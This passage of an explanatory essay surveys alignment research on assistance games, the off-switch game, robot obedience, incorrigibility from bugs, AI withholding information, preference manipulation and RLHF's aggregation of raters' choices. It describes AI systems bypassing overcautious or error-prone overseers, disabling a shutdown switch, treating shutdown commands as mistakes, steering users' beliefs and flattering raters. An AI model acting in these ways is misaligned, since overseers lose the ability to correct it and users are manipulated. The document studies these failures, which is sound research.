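These were small groups playing simple games, but the approach has a clear logic. It treats rationality as what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, which limits the method to people who choose in a certain way, and then tries to bring more people into the domain. Raters may not always cooperate, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

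Training raters also can't settle what counts as a mistake. A company could teach its raters to ignore length, and the bias of 0.8 might disappear from their comparisons. But if the chatbot's users do like longer answers, the company would have removed a preference rather than a mistake.

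## Would an AI defer to a human who makes mistakes?

An AI that is still learning what someone wants will sometimes be about to do something she would hate. If she tries to stop it, it could treat her as an obstacle, or it could conclude that it had probably misjudged her wishes. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proved that an AI that draws this conclusion has a reason to let her stop it. The simplest version of the proof assumes she never makes a mistake, and much of the later work is about what happens when she does.

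### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model now called an assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches her. If she reaches for coffee every morning, the robot should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

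Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as though nobody were watching her. In an assistance game she has a reason to teach the robot, as one of the group's examples shows. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that recognizes she is teaching it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

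But the robot has to understand the hint. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the model leaves out important details. If the two players can agree on a code in advance, an efficient solution may be that the human transmits her whole reward function and the robot then uses ordinary reinforcement learning. Real people have no such code, and finding an efficient way to communicate what they want is a large part of the problem.

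### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting gives the robot $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. Therefore

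$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

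| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4, the average loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average. Utility indifference, described earlier, left an agent with no reason to keep its shutdown button working. This robot has a reason, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but the robot would have no such reason to stay exposed to it, because lightning strikes don't depend on whether the action is good.

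### How often can the human be wrong?

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. The value of waiting is then

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10\,e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

If she makes mistakes a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 5 and the robot still defers. Once $e$ exceeds 0.4, waiting is worth less than 2, and the robot acts on its own.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, because whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure of an action defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no doubt at all defers only to someone who never errs.

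Sometimes we don't want an AI to defer to a human who makes mistakes. For example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But an AI that decides whether to defer by weighing the human's reliability against its own confidence will also ignore a competent adult if it is overconfident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a noisily rational human. She is easier to defer to because she makes most of her errors when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of its action's value is evenly balanced between good and bad, waiting for her decision is better than the alternatives, however noisy she is, as long as she is even slightly more likely to choose correctly than incorrectly.

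The result changes when a person's errors are mostly in one direction. An overcautious supervisor might block every harmful action but also block seven out of ten good ones. In the example above, waiting for her is worth $0.6 \times 10 \times 0.3 = 1.8$, while acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses her. If she instead approves everything, waiting is also worth 2. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone.

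So the result requires only that the human's decisions be informative enough to improve on the robot's best guess. That is a much weaker assumption than rationality, but it becomes harder to satisfy as AI systems get better at judging what people want.

For deference to be the robot's best option, the robot must also have no better source of information about what the human wants. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 5. Disabling its switch and reading her private messages would be worth 5.5 if the robot could then work out what she wants with only a 5% chance of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

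The argument that a robot will defer also assumes that asking has no downside, as Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave pointed out in 2022. For a robot that is 95% sure its action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.5, so it won't ask if interrupting her would reduce the value of waiting by more than 0.5.

Making the robot doubt everything would not solve these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot that is too uncertain is bad at choosing which action to propose, and it loses more value as the number of options grows.

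### Obeying orders or working out what she meant

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and may disobey it. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human wants, then does what seems best for her. The researchers proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. The worse her orders are, the more its disobedience can eventually help her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

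As this robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are already best. That is fine if its model of the human is right. In simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action, a robot whose model left out some of them disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a cleaning robot that considers speed and cost but not noise will treat "do it slowly" as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

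Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order but checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if it had heard no others. A robot with the right features should nearly always choose to follow an order considered alone. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were missing.

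The paper gives another reason not to aim for the theoretically optimal robot. That robot may act differently if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. A simpler robot, which just picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable, acts the same whether or not it judges this correctly.

### When the program has a bug

People want an off switch mainly in case something has gone wrong with the AI. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorems assume nothing has gone wrong. The faults he considers are in the AI's model of what people could want, regardless of what the AI believes about human error.

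In his example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. One AI in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the −50 as +54. It therefore rates the risky action as better whatever the human prefers, and nothing she does can change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI treats it as a human mistake.

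Suppose the programmers instead force the AI to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action and switch the AI off if it starts the risky one. This is worth 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But an AI that knows about the forced shutdown may avoid situations in which she can switch it off.

The trial period doesn't catch every bug either. Carey imagines a program that records a good action and a bad one under the same label. The program predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and then carries out the bad action forever.

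Defenders of the off-switch game accept the premise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is overconfident about its goals "will be difficult to correct", and they ask designers to represent uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. He would rather have a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He seems to be right. The theorem is a good argument for building AIs that are unsure of their goals, but it gives little reason to rely on that uncertainty in an emergency.

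Some recent designs don't rely on it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), deference is a separate objective that no amount of task reward can outweigh. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI learns from its training rewards when to ask for oversight.

### When the AI knows something she doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and kept her perfectly rational. In their main example she wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

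| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to decide from the version alone. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions, the AI always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number, but stops asking about one type of code when she can see the whole number. Her extra knowledge lets them divide the work in a new way that involves less asking. Letting the AI send her short messages can also reduce deference, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss.

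Garber and colleagues argue that a policy can be worrying even if it gives the human the best possible payoff in the game, because that payoff may not include everything she cares about. They acknowledge that they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Deciding what the human sees

An AI that cares about a person's decisions may also want to influence the information she bases them on. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why an assistant with exactly her goals might hide information from her.

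An AI may know something that it can't tell a user directly. If she asks for a list of software versions, the AI can remove any that it knows won't work on her machine. It may also try to learn her preferences. In one example, it disguises a choice between two similar computers as a choice between two different kinds, because her answer will help it with later decisions.

The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better, so its value to her is 4 on average. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, her expected result is

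$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} \approx 3.86 \quad\text{with the manual, and}\quad \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93 \quad\text{with the summary}$$

(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The AI therefore gives her the summary. This choice depends heavily on the formula, which implies that she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the manual has told her it is worse by 1. Most people would probably choose the better one. But long manuals are easy to misread, so giving her the summary may be sensible even if the calculation is flawed.

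The researchers also simulated a person choosing among five products. When her choices were almost random, the AI did best by hiding four of the products, effectively choosing for her. The more competent she was, the less the AI gained by hiding that many.

Assistance games can also produce honest behaviour. In another of the group's examples, an AI installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation fails half the time. The human gains 1 by running an experiment if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, she can't tell which happened, so she shouldn't run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation worked, which gets her 0.5 on average. The AI therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its own failures. RLHF, by contrast, can reward a system for hiding error messages from the people who rate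 it. The researchers also proved that if both sides can tell each other everything without using any time or other resources, there is a best solution in which the AI hides nothing. Since communication does take people time, they suggest that an AI could disclose when it has hidden something and let the user override it.

### From toy games to larger ones

Solving an assistance game means finding good strategies for both players while the robot is still uncertain. For years, researchers could do this only in tiny examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger ones, including a cooking task, but described them as still far from the real world.

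In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed what they call the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, and applied it to a game based on Minecraft in which the human could have any of more than $10^{400}$ goals. They name two obstacles to going further. Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and the approach needs an accurate model of how people behave, which faster computers won't provide.

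Two papers from 2026 show how much remains difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* finds exact solutions quickly, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee also requires the human to follow their half of the method, which real users may not do.

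In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) show why the model of the human still matters. Their AI can only make suggestions, which the user may reject. Suggesting the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than no help. A chess coach could make the same mistake by recommending a brilliant sacrifice to a beginner who won't find the next move.

### Contracts that leave things out

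The off-switch game assumes that the human knows her goals well enough to judge any action, even if she can't write them down. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) start from a more realistic view of the human, taken from economics and law. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mistakes in reward functions are as routine as gaps in contracts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to score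 in advance.

Designers should choose rewards differently once they stop assuming that they can specify everything they want. Economists have found that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Likewise, a designer may do better to weaken or omit a reward for something easy to measure, such as a self-driving car's speed, if she can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers.

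Economists also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A supervisor who has an off switch but can't tell what the AI is doing has only formal authority.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a company hires a woman to carry boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it and that she might have to pay. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Uncertainty about its owner's goals won't help if the robot doesn't consider that its owner might care about vases. This is the missing-feature problem that Milli and colleagues found. Knowledge of what people generally expect could supply the missing feature.

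Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need outside norms of this kind, but they don't think programmers can simply write the norms in. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care very much if it is sacred to them.

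## Is there a fixed human reward function to learn?

Many alignment methods fit one reward function to people's choices and then treat it as what people want. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to measure how common the underlying assumptions are. They found that 87% of the papers used some form of utility maximization, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 53% treated values as static. Most (79%) never explained what "values" meant.

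The researchers started from four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and kept the 94 that dealt with values in more than a passing way. Because RLHF maximizes a reward function by design, a sample built from RLHF papers was bound to contain a lot of utility maximization. The 53% is the least reliable figure, because the two people who coded each paper agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or dynamic, compared with about 85% on utility and on preferences.

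The coding rules also counted a paper as static if it didn't explain how values change. Leaving change out of a model is only an abstraction, whereas saying that values never change is an idealization. But the difference disappears in practice if engineers keep optimizing the same reward function for years.

The idea of a fixed human reward function assumes that a person's preferences don't change, that they all fit on a single scale, and that different people's scales can be merged into one. All three assumptions can fail even if nobody makes mistakes when choosing.

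### Preferences that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model in which preferences change. A person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how she judges events, including her beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. When the AI takes an action $a_t$, it can affect both the state of the world, $s$, and the person:

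$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that state he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an AI that tries to please Bob as he is at each moment can show him conspiracy theories for ten steps and get −100 once, then +100 nine times. The total of 800 is more than it would get by doing nothing, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

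Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers might give such an AI:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI gains even more by changing her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI locks in her early views |
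| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | The AI can do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | The AI ignores long-term harm |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and the AI may still change her |
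| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of her must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of models, maximizing real-time reward always favours changing the person if the change allows a higher long-run average reward and the AI plans far enough ahead. They compare RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn higher ratings by flattering or misleading raters.

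Optimizing Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn the function, the AI keeps him one and pulls him back if he starts to lose interest. Learning the function again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

Serving someone's initial goals can even require changing them as a person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless the AI motivates him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An AI that maximizes his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is. The natural-shifts objective does the same, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

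Shortening the AI's planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, since the AI can't carry out a plan that takes longer than its horizon. But it encourages other kinds, such as clickbait, which raises engagement today but reduces users' trust in the site later. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The researchers designed these tiny examples to make objectives fail. The examples prove that each of the eight objectives can go wrong, but not how often it would. However, the model also makes the AI's task easier by assuming that designers already know all of a person's possible reward functions and how she moves between them.

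The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. Suppose the AI is a fitness coach, and Bob hates running until the AI makes him do it, then loves it. Every number could stay the same, yet many people would approve of what the AI does. Designers need normative assumptions to tell a welcome change from manipulation, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer needed them to tell goals from mistakes.

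*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, measured against how they would develop under a baseline policy. This limit would slow down the fitness coach as much as the conspiracy theories.

### Values without a common scale

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it implies that any two outcomes can be compared. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that this is true of human values. He argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them can't be resolved without sacrificing something important.

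*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between the two, like the woman choosing between the egg and the album. The paper also cites experiments that found such gaps in real people.

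The usual RLHF formula cannot represent a preferential gap, where a rater neither prefers one answer to another nor values them equally. Suppose a rater has such a gap between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and picks each half the time. The formula gives the two answers equal rewards. Then someone corrects a small error in the blunt answer, and the rater picks the corrected version over the old one 73% of the time, which the formula treats as a reward difference of 1. The formula therefore predicts that she will also pick the corrected blunt answer over the gentle one 73% of the time. But if she has a gap, she will still pick each about half the time.

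Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In the model they suggest, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs these standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides. RLHF records only the decision. If a rater chose the gentle answer because the user had just lost a parent, a reward function that doesn't capture this reason may also reward gentle answers when a user wants his code checked.

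Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that keeping a separate score for each value, an obvious fix, only postpones the problem. A system that moderates online posts might score each post separately for free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, but it still has to leave the post up or take it down. To decide, it can use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, but people can't review every post.

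Spizzirri considers an arbitrary choice a failure of alignment, which seems too strong for a system that serves one person. If a woman has no preference between two holidays, a friend who books one at random hasn't failed her. But the moderation system decides for millions of people, many of whom have firm and opposing views about the post, so one person's preferential gap can't justify its choice.

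### Merging different people's preferences

The best-known theoretical case for merging preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI does too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one option to another, so does the AI. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

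$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't say how much weight each person should get, and it doesn't cover people with preferential gaps.

RLHF doesn't compute this sum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ, it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function flexible enough to give each answer any score. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the rewards finite, the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every answer $a$,

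$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

where $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters picked $a$ over $b$. The right side adds up how often $a$ really wins against each other answer, and the left side adds up how often the fitted rewards predict it will win. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. Apart from a change of scale, that average is the Borda count.

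Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. A colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour:

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 4 | 7 |
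| Blue | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by three votes to two. So the answer RLHF favours can depend on which other answers were in the comparisons. Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall to 4 points and green would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6. In practice, a trained model wouldn't always answer "red", because RLHF usually penalises moving far from the model's original behaviour.

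Red may not be a bad choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus, and here red is nobody's last choice, while two people rank blue last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer the maximal lotteries rule, which always picks the option that beats every other head to head, if one exists. When majorities form a cycle, it picks at random among the leading options.

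Majority rule is also flawed, because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the grant would then raise average utility by 1.2, but majority rule and RLHF both favour leaving it out because most users would rather read something else.

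The fitted reward function doesn't capture the size of that gain because it is fitted as if all the comparisons came from one person. If a single noisily rational rater picks one answer 80% of the time, the formula correctly gives about 1.39 as how much better she finds it. If 80% of raters always pick one answer and 20% always pick the other, the formula gives the same 1.39, although the split shows only how many people prefer each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, no matter how many it has.

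RLHF does rank answers by their average utility when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) offers a partial defence that covers raters who are themselves noisy. Under its assumptions, the best option's average utility is at most

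$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner, where $\beta$ is again the reliability of each rater's choices, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the limit is 1.17, so little can be lost. At $\beta = 10$ it is about 25. Merging is therefore fairly safe when individual raters are unsure, and much riskier when they are certain and disagree.

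Whether RLHF follows majority preferences also depends on how a company collects its comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that it does if a single rater labels each comparison. The paper also cites a result by Liu and colleagues that some cycle among majority preferences becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows, in which case there may be no majority winner.

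Engineers run into the same difficulty when they combine different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward functions to comparisons in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested these functions on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The function fitted only to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts. The function fitted only to the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was no better than chance. The function fitted to both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25%.

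The researchers then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This penalized answers that did well by one standard and badly by the other. The rate fell to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How long, and for which tasks, does the assumption hold?

RLHF relies on all three claims, and it still helped turn programs that continue text into useful assistants. One reason is that raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment, but they accept a single reward function for tasks like buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. People doing these things readily trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. Spizzirri also concedes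 that a fixed specification is often adequate when a tool has a limited task and people monitor it from outside.

The assumption of a fixed reward function may also be good enough when the aim is modest. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that researchers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid a catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values. Burns and colleagues may be right, since people who disagree about almost everything can still agree that they don't want to die. But avoiding a catastrophe this way wouldn't justify using the same reward function for decisions people disagree about, such as which patient gets a kidney.

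Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how stable people's views are on who should get a kidney. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose between pairs of hypothetical patients. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

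Some of this is noise. But the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't produce that pattern. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which might mean they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored. We can't tell which from their choices alone, so it is unclear whether an AI should follow the earlier answers or the later ones.

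On hard moral questions, then, a fixed reward function may start to go out of date within two weeks, though it will still predict most of a person's answers. A preference for correct arithmetic should last much longer. The amount of time that passes also matters less than what the AI does during it. A companion that a user talks to every day for a year has far more opportunity to change what the user wants than a chatbot that answers one question. If developers train the companion to earn high ratings over the whole year, it is in the same position as the AI that learned to please Bob.

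Designers could try to cover many tasks by fitting a separate reward function to each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a system then adds up its rewards across tasks, it gains by steering users towards the tasks where it scores best. They suggest giving the system no preference between sequences of tasks, which extends Thornley's proposal for shutdown. So far, training has given language models only part of what Thornley's proposal requires.

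A fixed reward function is defensible as what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, limited to short interactions and to tasks where people readily make trade-offs. A company that turns its chatbot into a long-term personal assistant leaves that domain, even if it doesn't change how it trains the model.

### What could replace it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI with the norms of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf. The researchers argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, because raters judge whether answers are helpful or harmless rather than whether they like them.

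An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why this is attractive. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. A system that maximizes her preferences has to determine whether her earlier or later preference counts. A good human assistant might just remind her of what she said, and then order the burger if she still wanted it.

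This approach assumes that people broadly agree on what a role requires, and that its norms don't conflict. Spizzirri objects that an instruction to be helpful and harmless describes a conflict without resolving it. And if a company learns what "harmless" means from many raters' comparisons, it again merges their judgments by something like a Borda count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use contractualism to decide what the norms should be. Contractualist theories base moral or political rules on what people could agree to. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up preferences might lead us to allow it, but a contractualist could give copyright holders a veto because they have reasonable grounds to object.

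This assumes that everyone affected can bargain on fair terms, or has someone to speak for them. Where people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they *would* agree to. But working out those norms requires a model of what people want and how they reason, which may need its own idealizations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a few norms far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. That is plausible, since drivers with very different religions follow the same traffic laws. When a system affects hardly anyone but its user, different people can use different systems.

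Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, reject the idea that people with enough time and information would converge on a single ethics. They ask instead how people who will go on disagreeing can live together. Their "appropriateness framework" has four principles. AI systems should know the context they are working in, communities should be able to shape the systems they use, the systems should keep adapting to feedback, and many overlapping authorities should govern them. Context matters because, for example, a mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support.

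The framework assumes that disagreement will last. Leibo and colleagues adopt this as a working premise and support it with studies of disagreements that persist despite education and reflection. The framework also relies on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to settle disputes between communities. A community's norms may be unjust to some of its own members, so somebody still has to decide which limits apply to everyone.

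Continual adaptation is meant to handle changing values, and some such process is necessary. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that even personalized assistants target a user's current preferences, although values shift between generations and sometimes change abruptly. But an AI that learns from approval can gain by changing what people approve of, just as it could with Bob. Leibo and colleagues recognize that a powerful AI might manipulate the feedback, and they call for decentralized feedback that gets stronger when something tries to manipulate it. Adapting faster makes the system less likely to hold people to norms they have abandoned, but it also makes the system quicker to follow changes it caused itself.

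## Why can a small error in an assumed objective cause a large failure?

A slightly wrong objective can cause a large failure because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the objective is wrong. By contrast, a physicist who treats a gas as ideal gets the pressure slightly wrong, but the error doesn't change how the gas behaves.

Suppose a reward function scores 1,000 answers on a scale that should run from 0 to 10. It scores 999 of them correctly but gives a 12 to a worthless answer that should get 0. The average score is too high by only 0.012, so the function describes the answers very well overall. But anyone who uses it to pick the best answer will get the worthless one every time.

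### When a government relies on a regularity

The economist Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in 1976. He argued that a pattern in past data is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people may change their behaviour in response to it.

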